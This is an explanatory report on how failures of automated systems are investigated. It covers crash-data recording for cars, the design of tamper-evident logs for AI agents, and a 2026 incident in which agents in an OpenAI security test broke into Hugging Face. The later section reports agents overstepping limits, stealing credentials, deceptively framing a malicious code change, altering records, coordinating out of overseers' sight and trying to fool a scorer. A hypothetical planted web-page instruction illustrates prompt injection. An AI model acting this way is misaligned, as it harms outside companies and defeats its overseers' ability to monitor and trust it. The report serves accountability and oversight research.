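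Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. That July, with Tesla's appeal pending, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages.

Even if Tesla made an honest mistake, the victims waited more than five years for a file the company had received within minutes of the crash. They got it only because the police had kept the hardware and a hacker knew how to read it. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

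Crash data can also help a manufacturer. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, July 2026).

### Event data recorders

Most new American cars contain an event data recorder, a small memory device that is usually in the airbag controller. Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations does not require manufacturers to install one, but it specifies what any installed recorder must store, including speed, throttle position, braking and seat belt use. The original rule required two readings a second for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA raised this to ten readings a second for 20 seconds, and set September 2027 as the first deadline for manufacturers.

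Outsiders can get this record much more easily than Tesla's snapshot. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need consent, a court order or another legal exception, such as a federal safety investigation, to access it. Manufacturers must make sure a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. These rules do not cover the much richer data on a manufacturer's servers.

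An event data recorder would have left out most of what mattered in the Tempe crash. It would have shown a car travelling at about 44 mph with nobody braking, which looks like ordinary distracted driving. Part 563 does not require the recorder to store video, a list of objects the sensors detected or whether an automated system was driving.

The recorder might not have saved any data. The rule requires it to save data when an airbag deploys or when the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. Hitting a pedestrian often slows a heavy car by less than that, and Uber's car lost only about 2 mph in the first 0.7 seconds after impact.

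### Recording who was driving

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a separate record of whether the human or the system was driving. The car must log when the system switches on or off, how the driver takes over, requests for the driver to take control, emergency manoeuvres and serious faults. Manufacturers must protect the data against tampering and make sure that investigators can retrieve it after a crash. The United States is not a party to the agreement under which countries apply this regulation.

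This log helps determine who was responsible for the driving, but it has no images and does not record why the system acted as it did. Its times need only be accurate to within a second, so in Tempe it would have shown that the operator took control just before the collision, but not that she did so only 0.02 seconds before. A hasty reader could conclude that a human had been driving when the car hit the pedestrian.

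### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, avoids that mistake by requiring companies to report certain crashes if the automated or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Until 2025, companies had to report serious crashes within one day of learning about them and update the report on the tenth day.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 replaced those two reports with a single one, due within five days. It also dropped the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. For automated driving systems, it exempted minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. The longer deadline is sensible, because a company often knows little on the first day. A longer deadline would not have helped with Cruise, which knew about the dragging before it filed its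 first report.

The order leaves several gaps:

- It covers crashes but not near misses.
- It does not collect the number of miles driven, so the reports alone cannot show which system crashes more often.
- It depends on companies learning about crashes. A manufacturer whose cars send data automatically will hear of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and may look more dangerous as a result.
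- Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, which leaves the public with little more than the date, place and type of damage.

Crash reporting is compulsory, and companies get no protection comparable to what pilots receive for reporting to NASA. NHTSA therefore has to check that they comply. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had reported some crashes months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

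### Waymo's 2026 record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

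Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing. If so, the Standing General Order did not require a report, even though the same error at a different moment could have killed a construction worker. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reported that the company did not yet have a fix for one of them.

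Waymo's overall safety figures are much better than those events suggest. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Outsiders can check many of the crashes against the reports to NHTSA, but the comparison also depends on Waymo's count of its miles and on where and when its cars drove. The human crash rate is also uncertain, because people do not report every crash to the police.

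Errors of this kind are unlikely to explain all of an 82% gap, so Waymo probably has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where it operates. But an independent researcher would need its detailed driving data to confirm the size of the difference, or to find the kinds of road where the advantage disappears. A new fault, such as failing to recognise a closed freeway, is also hard to detect from an average until it has injured enough people to change the figures.

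### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with several of these problems before driverless cars become common there. It makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself and lets the government demand safety information from that company. Giving false information or withholding information relevant to safety can be a crime, and the offence is more serious if someone later dies or is seriously injured because of the concealed danger.

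The act also provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. Their role resembles the NTSB's, but they will specialise in automated vehicles. The British government has said it plans to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027.

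## What a record of an AI agent must contain

Regulators can specify in advance what a car's event data recorder should store, because speed and braking matter in almost every crash. Nobody has yet settled on such a list for AI agents. An agent may use a dozen tools from other companies, and the evidence that explains one failure may be irrelevant to the next. A sensible way to design the record is to start with the explanations an investigator might have to choose between, then work out what evidence would tell them apart.

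### The ethical black box

The idea of a flight recorder for machines that make decisions predates today's AI agents. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots continuously record their sensor readings and internal status so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The standard has fields for what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its motors, what the motors did, and each decision with its reason. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot change how the robot behaves. Each entry gives both the robot's time and the recorder's, in case their clocks disagree. The recorder also holds the name and contact details of the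 person responsible for the robot.

The draft makes almost all of the operational data optional, including the decisions. That is reasonable for sensor data, since robots have different sensors, but it means a robot could comply without recording a single decision. The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full, a feature that *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) took from aircraft and car recorders. The Alaska Airlines investigators had no cockpit audio because the aircraft's recorder had overwritten it.

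*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposed that independent auditors check that a highly automated system has a risk assessment before use, an audit trail for analysing failures, and proof that it follows local rules. The group, which included a former chairman of the NTSB, warned that a recorder achieves little unless people also collect testimony and physical evidence and interpret them alongside the data. It also suggested that insurers could refuse to cover systems without logs, and that no-fault compensation for victims would give developers less reason to hide their mistakes.

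### Matching evidence to causes

Ezell and colleagues also specify the evidence that would test each of their three types of cause: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Their system factors include the agent's scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's input and turns its output into tool calls. A cognitive error can occur when the agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out.

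| Evidence | Examples | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | User's request, web pages, tool replies, written reasoning, actions, times | All three types |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, model version, settings, access to the model for replay | System factors, and any explanation that needs a replay |
| Tool information | Version, permissions, errors, state before and after use | Contextual factors |

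A record of an AI agent needs more than activity logs. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, disclosed that the cause was a change to the chatbot's standing instructions. An outsider with every conversation but no change log could only have guessed at this cause.

### One order, three explanations

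In a hypothetical case, a factory uses an AI agent to buy parts. A manager types "reorder door hinges, usual quantity". The agent looks up the usual quantity in the stock system and finds that it is 1,000 hinges. It then opens the supplier's web page, which sells hinges in boxes of ten, and orders 1,000 boxes instead of 100, so the factory receives 10,000 hinges.

There are at least three possible causes:

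- **A planted instruction.** Someone hid text in the supplier's page telling automated buyers that the minimum order is 10,000 hinges.
- **A misread unit.** The agent took the figure of 1,000 hinges to mean 1,000 boxes.
- **A faulty tool reply.** The stock system returned 10,000 when its database said 1,000.

The order is identical in all three cases, so an investigator cannot distinguish them using a log of the agent's actions. The investigator needs the text the agent received before it acted.

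| Log field | Planted instruction | Misread unit | Faulty tool reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock system's reply | 1,000 hinges | 1,000 hinges | 10,000 hinges |
| Text of the supplier's page | Contains the hidden instruction | Normal | Normal |
| Order sent | 1,000 boxes | 1,000 boxes | 1,000 boxes |
| Written reasoning, if any | May mention a minimum order | May treat 1,000 as boxes | May divide 10,000 by ten |

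The stock system's reply is the easiest field to check. If the logged quantity is 10,000, the investigator compares it with the stock database, since a colleague might have changed the usual quantity on purpose. If the reply is correct, the investigator next searches the supplier's page for instructions. The log must hold the page's full text as the agent received it, including anything invisible to a person using a browser. A web address alone is not enough, because whoever planted the text may have since removed it.

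If both inputs are correct, the error probably arose between reading and ordering. Ezell and colleagues list the user's request and outside information only as evidence about context. Here, they are also evidence of a cognitive error, because investigators can't recognise a misreading without the text that the agent misread.

The scaffolding could also have changed the number after the model produced it. To rule this out, the record needs both the model's output and the order the factory sent. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, similarly argues that investigators need to know what crossed the network, and that an agent framework's own log may omit some of it.

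Agents can cause plenty of harm without an attacker, so it would be a mistake to assume an attack from the start. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents and similar systems. Of these, 110 were real attacks or attempts, and 92 of those caused harm. Another 92 were failures that no attacker had triggered, and 87 of those caused harm. Public disclosures are a poor guide to how often either kind of event happens.

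Each of the three causes needs a different repair. The factory could screen web pages for instructions, require a unit with every quantity, or fix the stock software. But a rule requiring a person to approve unusually large orders would have stopped the hinge order in every case, so the missing rule may be the root cause most worth correcting. Investigators can't learn from the agent's log why the factory had no such rule. For that, they need what Sidhu and colleagues call organisational context, such as records of design changes, safeguards and who had to approve what.

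### What a real agent leaves behind

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

The transcripts were the most informative source. OpenClaw gives every tool call a number and records the same number with the reply, along with the time and whether an error occurred. In the hinge case, an investigator could use these numbers to pair the stock query with its answer. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so the evidence survives.

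The traces also had serious gaps:

- OpenClaw does not permanently store the full context, meaning all the text that the software passed to the model at a given step. Investigators have to piece it together from instructions, memory files and earlier messages.
- If a user edits one of those memory files by hand, the transcript does not record the change.
- The software keeps separate runtime logs but deletes those more than 24 hours old when it starts up. Restarting a misbehaving agent, which is a natural thing to do, can therefore destroy evidence.
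- When the agent gives part of a task to a second agent, the second agent's transcript labels the instruction as coming from a user. Someone who read only that transcript might blame a person for a decision the first agent made.

These gaps and the hinge case suggest what an outside investigator would need from a record:

1. a number for each run, linked to any run that started it, with the name of the person who requested the work and the permissions the agent had;
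2. the exact versions of the model, scaffolding and standing instructions, with settings such as temperature;
3. the full context at each step;
4. the model's output, including any written reasoning and a note of whether that reasoning is complete or a summary;
5. each tool call and its reply, under a shared number, as they crossed the network;
6. the state of the tool before and after, such as the contents of a shopping basket;
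7. human approvals and refusals, and any changes to permissions;
8. the time of each event, from clocks that the operator regularly checks.

Most of this passes through the deployer's own software, so the deployer can record it without the developer's help. The main exceptions are the complete reasoning, the exact model version and the internal state of other companies' tools.

### Which evidence disappears first

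Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's working memory and ending with its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a similar order for AI systems, from the most fleeting to the most durable:

1. the memory of the chips that run the model;
2. the full context passed to the model;
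3. network traffic and tool calls in transit;
4. the working memory of the server that runs the agent;
5. logs of requests and responses, if anyone switched them on;
6. the collection of documents that the agent searches;
7. saved traces of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory;
8. the model's weights, the numbers that training produced;
9. the training data and the history of how the developer used it.

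Evidence at the top of the list may last less than a second, so an investigator can rarely collect it unless someone had arranged to record it. Evidence at the bottom may last for years, but usually only the developer has it. The organisation that first notices the harm is therefore likely to be too late to collect some of the evidence and to lack permission to see the rest.

The chips' memory is not worth capturing, because current tools can recover almost nothing useful from it. Saving the context is much more worthwhile, because it is ordinary text, would otherwise be lost, and would answer most of the questions in the hinge case.

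### Full, partial and no access

The same paper classifies investigations by how much of the system an investigator can access. An investigator with full ("white-box") access has the model's weights and training data. One with partial ("grey-box") access has logs, instructions and tool records but not the model itself. One with "black-box" access sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with a hypothetical financial adviser, an AI agent that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction:

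- The developer compares the behaviour with its training data and traces it to corrupted examples, with high confidence.
- The financial firm tests a suspicious document in the agent's files and finds that it does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The firm also establishes that its policy checks ran as configured. It has medium confidence in its account.
- The regulator can demonstrate a pattern of harmful advice but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its inputs. By the time it investigates, the developer has updated the model. Its confidence is low.

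This ranking reflects what each party could find out, not whether others should believe its findings. The developer has the best evidence but also the strongest motive to blame somebody else. Its methods for linking behaviour to training data are approximate in large models, and outsiders would struggle to repeat them. A regulator that accepted the developer's finding without access of its own would depend on the developer, just as investigators had to rely on Tesla to say what data it held.

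Investigators can diagnose many failures without full access. The factory could distinguish between the three explanations of the hinge order using its own logs and those of the stock system. It would need the developer's help only with deeper questions, such as why the model followed instructions on a web page or whether a recent update had made it worse at handling units.

### Making changes detectable

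The company that keeps a log may be at fault, so an investigator needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log. A common method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

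To protect a whole log, the software links the hashes in a chain. If r_i is the i-th record and H is the hash function, then

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)

The symbol || means that the software joins the previous hash and the new record end to end before hashing them. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

In the hinge case, r_1 might be the manager's request, r_2 the stock system's reply, r_3 the supplier's page and r_4 the order. Suppose the stock system wrongly replied 10,000, and its vendor, which also keeps the log, later changes r_2 to 1,000. That changes h_2, which is used to calculate h_3, so h_3 and then h_4 change too. Anyone who kept the original h_4 can repeat the calculation and see that the result no longer matches. Deleting or rearranging records would have the same effect.

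But the vendor could recalculate every hash after making the change and present a new, consistent chain, so someone outside the company must hold the latest hash before a dispute begins. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires others to trust the operator. The outsider could be a timestamping service, a public log like those that track websites' security certificates, or a blockchain. It would receive only the hash, typically 32 bytes, which would not reveal what the records contain. If the vendor deposits a hash once an hour, it can still rewrite records made since the last deposit without detection.

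The draft standard for the ethical black box uses a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage but offers little protection against someone who edits a record and then recalculates the checksum.

If the stock system sends the wrong number, or the logging software records an approval that no manager gave, a hash chain preserves the false entry. It also cannot prove that the log is complete, because an event that never reached the recorder has no hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system that combines hash chains with outside deposits, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

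The best remedy for false or missing entries is a second record that somebody else keeps. The supplier has its own copy of the order, and the model's provider probably has a bill that shows how many calls were made. The Consolidated Audit Trail likewise requires both brokers to report a transfer. Even two logs on one computer can help. Gruber and Hilgert suggest that a tool call recorded in OpenClaw's runtime log but missing from its transcript may be a sign of tampering.

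Hash chains complicate privacy because erasing a customer's details from a record breaks the chain. One solution is to encrypt each record and build the chain from the encrypted versions. Destroying a record's key then makes that record unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

### Replaying the order

Besides running the model again with one condition changed, an investigator can play back the recorded replies without calling the model at all.

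Playback is the more reliable of the two, and it is good for testing repairs. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a version where an engineer runs new code at chosen points and uses recorded replies everywhere else. For the hinges, the engineer could add a limit on order size, play back the recorded run and see whether the limit stops the order. In a test on six recorded failures, full playback reproduced each run identically 20 times. But playback takes substantial preparation. For teams of agents, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) says the record must include every exchange with a model or tool, the order of those exchanges, how they depended on one another, and the configuration needed to restart the system.

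Playback cannot show why the model ordered 1,000 boxes, because it only repeats the model's recorded output. To find out, investigators have to run the model again, making a different change to test each possible cause. They can delete the hidden text from the supplier's page, write "1,000 single hinges, not boxes" in the stock reply, or replace a wrong 10,000 with 1,000.

A single rerun is almost useless because the agent's output is sampled randomly, so investigators should compare how often the error occurs over many runs. If the agent orders 1,000 boxes in 60 of 100 runs with the original page, but in only 3 of 100 with the hidden text removed, the text almost certainly made the error more likely. If the figures were 7 and 6, investigators should look for another cause, even though the hidden text was a real attempt at manipulation.

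Investigators need more runs to detect rare faults. If an agent makes a mistake in one run in 50, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 50 runs is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Investigators would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Changes in the tools' replies are a second obstacle to rerunning the agent. The supplier may have rewritten its page and the factory's stock will have changed, so the rerun should use recorded replies. But those cover only the questions the agent asked the first time. If it now looks up a different supplier, the investigators must either invent a reply or abandon the run. They also need a simulated ordering tool, because the rerun could otherwise place another real order for hinges.

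The third obstacle, a model that the developer has since retired or quietly changed, is the hardest for an outsider to overcome. If the current version orders 100 boxes every time, investigators learn little about the version that ordered 1,000. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. Investigators would then know which model they needed, but somebody would still have to keep a working copy of it.

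### How much storage it would take

Cost is an obvious objection to records this detailed. The following estimate is for a company that makes a million runs a day and keeps the logs for six months, the minimum period in the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. It assumes that:

- each run calls the model 20 times;
- the first call contains 40 kilobytes of text, roughly 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and each step adds 8 kilobytes;
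- the company keeps one uncompressed copy, at $20 per terabyte per month.

A run then produces 40 + (20 × 8) = 200 kilobytes of distinct text. Over six months (183 days), 183 million runs produce about 37 terabytes. Saving the entire context again at every step would take 2.3 megabytes per run, because each step repeats everything before it. Screenshots from an agent that uses a browser would take much more space, at an assumed 500 kilobytes each.

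| What the company keeps | Per run | Six months | Monthly cost once full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece of text once | 0.2 MB | 37 TB | $730 |
| Full context at every step | 2.3 MB | 425 TB | $8,500 |
| Each piece of text once, plus 20 screenshots | 10.2 MB | 1,870 TB | $37,000 |

The option that uses the least storage loses no information if the software also records which pieces of text it combined at each step. With 40 records per run, the hashes add only about 0.23 terabytes over the six months.

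Agents that work for hours would need more storage. A run of 200 steps instead of 20 would take about eight times as much space if each piece were saved once, and about 70 times as much if the full context were saved again at every step. Backups would increase the storage needed, and compression would reduce it.

Even if these assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten, a company that can pay for a million agent runs a day can afford to store the text. It would produce about 15 billion records a year, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the Consolidated Audit Trail took in during 2024. Security and staff would probably cost more than storage. The logs would contain customers' details and perhaps passwords, which makes them worth stealing, and staff would have to remove private material before an outsider could read them.

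### Written reasoning as evidence

The main limit of any such record is that investigators can see what an agent did but have to infer why. The agent's written reasoning helps, but it is only partial evidence of what caused an action.

Some of a model's reasoning never reaches the deployer. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the model's provider returns, and that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries instead of the full text. They found one Gemini model's summaries informative. But a summary could leave out the line about boxes that an investigator needed, and the deployer would have no way of knowing.

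Even a model's complete reasoning can mislead, and the model has some control over what that reasoning shows. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes explanations that someone can test from stories that rationalise an outcome afterwards.

Written reasoning is most useful as a source of explanations to test. If the purchasing agent wrote "supplier requires at least 10,000", the investigators know which sentence to delete from the page before rerunning the order. If the agent then orders 100 boxes, its written reason probably explains the original order. If it still orders 1,000, the investigators should doubt that reason and test the other explanations, starting with the units.

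## The 2026 investigations of AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Investigators later had more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents wrote and did, but still could not explain everything that happened.

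### Missed warnings from May to July

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes three occasions:

- Around 26 May, a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test, and saw that agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
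- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter settings and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that when the tests restarted, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents either did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant. The evidence seems to have stayed with the lower-level teams that had dealt with each event, whereas in the Boeing 737 MAX case the people who could have grounded the aircraft had read the evidence.

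OpenAI then took another week to realise that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI's security staff to the test. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company.

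Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It also said that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. The match between the two companies' records was much stronger evidence than the server's name alone, because attackers often work through other people's machines. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

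OpenAI now uses AI to monitor its agents' chains of thought much more widely. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for. Staff had also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so a third would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. It may therefore matter more that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

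### Three investigators and six days

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. It invited them back on 5 August, after they raised questions about how it had chosen the data, and again on 15 August to examine a more complete set.

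The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment and any collaboration between agents. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

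Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. The three investigators spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and could ask for more data, though they could not search the company's systems. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI raised METR's usage limits tenfold between the first visit and the last.

The most serious restriction was that the investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out replay during the investigation. Someone could still try replay later, because OpenAI kept the encrypted model.

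### Gaps in the evidence

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' main message board. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought.

For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way show agents in the middle of an attack and may miss what led up to it. For the third visit, OpenAI instead selected agents that had used the main board during the test, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The larger set changed the findings. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of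 events and of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during the last visit. Until then, the team had mistaken an agent's name for a phase of a project.

The fuller set still had several gaps:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators estimated them, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
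- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended early.
- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained results that agents had deliberately altered. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. They could not rule out subtler ones.
- Agents also exchanged some messages outside the main board.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the servers that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed old messages, but could not exclude it.

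Regular deposits of hashes with an outsider would have let the investigators check whether anyone had changed the stored messages or transcripts.

The two reports published that day conflict about the alterations. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which they took to be the real record. The two statements may refer to different logs or different sets of attempts. Neither team checked the other's claim. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was not part of their remit.

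To estimate how much they were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Allowing for missing portions, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

This check was useful and took little work. With a sample of 100, a figure of 90% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that the set was nearly complete. The earlier 285 transcripts could have covered at most a quarter of the 1,200 or so agents on the board. But the check starts from messages on the board, so it cannot detect anything an agent sent by another route or successfully deleted.

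### Using AI to read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, the whole set would run to nearly four billion tokens, or about three billion words. One person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need almost a century to read them all.

The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and checked what they could by hand. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford.

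Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Bias was harder to correct. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change, described in harmless-sounding terms, to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

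GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Having another developer's model do some of the reading would have been a useful check, since two unrelated models are less likely to share a bias. Still, an investigation on this scale was not possible without AI readers. Its findings deserve more trust when a person could easily check them. The existence of an attack plan, for example, is easy to confirm from a quoted message. A claim that something was rare is much weaker, because the software may have missed cases. Platformer reports that an automated search found only three to six cases in which agents briefly considered alerting a human, but the true number could be higher.

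### What the investigation established

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

In its own report, OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. The outside investigators' most valuable finding was that the agents already had a way to produce the required answers. They concluded that the agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

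The two explanations call for different fixes. A company that believes its agents' goal was to get the answers will guard the answers better. If their goal was to deceive the scorer, hiding the answers would have made little difference, and the company needs to find out why its training produced agents that worked so hard at deception. The evidence for the second explanation is good because it comes from the agents' messages to one another and their actions, as well as their chains of thought. It still depends partly on the AI readers and on a model nobody could rerun.

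Both reports blame the test's impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the flaws cannot be exploited. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If the creators' estimate is right, models must have had answers accepted for at least about 70 tasks that had no legitimate solution. A score higher than legitimate solutions could produce would be a simple warning sign for anyone running such a test.

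### What stayed open

The biggest open question is how the behaviour arose in training, since the answer would show what to change. OpenAI searched old training runs and found that its models had earned rewards for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both became more common as training went on. It also found that models had learned to pass notes to one another through improvised channels. This explanation fits what the agents did in July, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to check it, and only OpenAI had the training records.

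The investigators also could not explain why the attack slowed when it did. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. The investigators suspected that some outside process had ended these agents' runs, but did not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI's staff had not yet recognised the attack, so luck may have played a large part in its decline.

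Other questions fell outside the agreement, such as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether they used the same board to attack other targets. The exact instructions to the agents also remain private. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions made clear that agents should use only the intended flaw. However, OpenAI's report omits the wording, and the company did not respond to a question about it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

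### Who chose the investigators

Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for bringing in outsiders and call the three investigators among the most respected people in their field. They object that the company that built the model "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI chose the dates, the questions and the first set of transcripts, and it could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version for OpenAI. The company allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others.

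The redactions seem less damaging than a restriction on the questions investigators can ask. The investigators could say publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they stated that it had not, except where they noted it in the text. If investigators are not allowed to examine a question, disclosing the restriction does not supply the missing findings.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage firms from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB does not face that problem with Boeing, because Boeing cannot refuse an investigation. Microsoft could have refused to help the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the board did not need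 Microsoft's permission to publish.

METR largely agrees with its critics about the arrangement. The report praises OpenAI for setting an excellent precedent, but Cotra wrote separately that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI gave outsiders more than the law required and the next company may give less.

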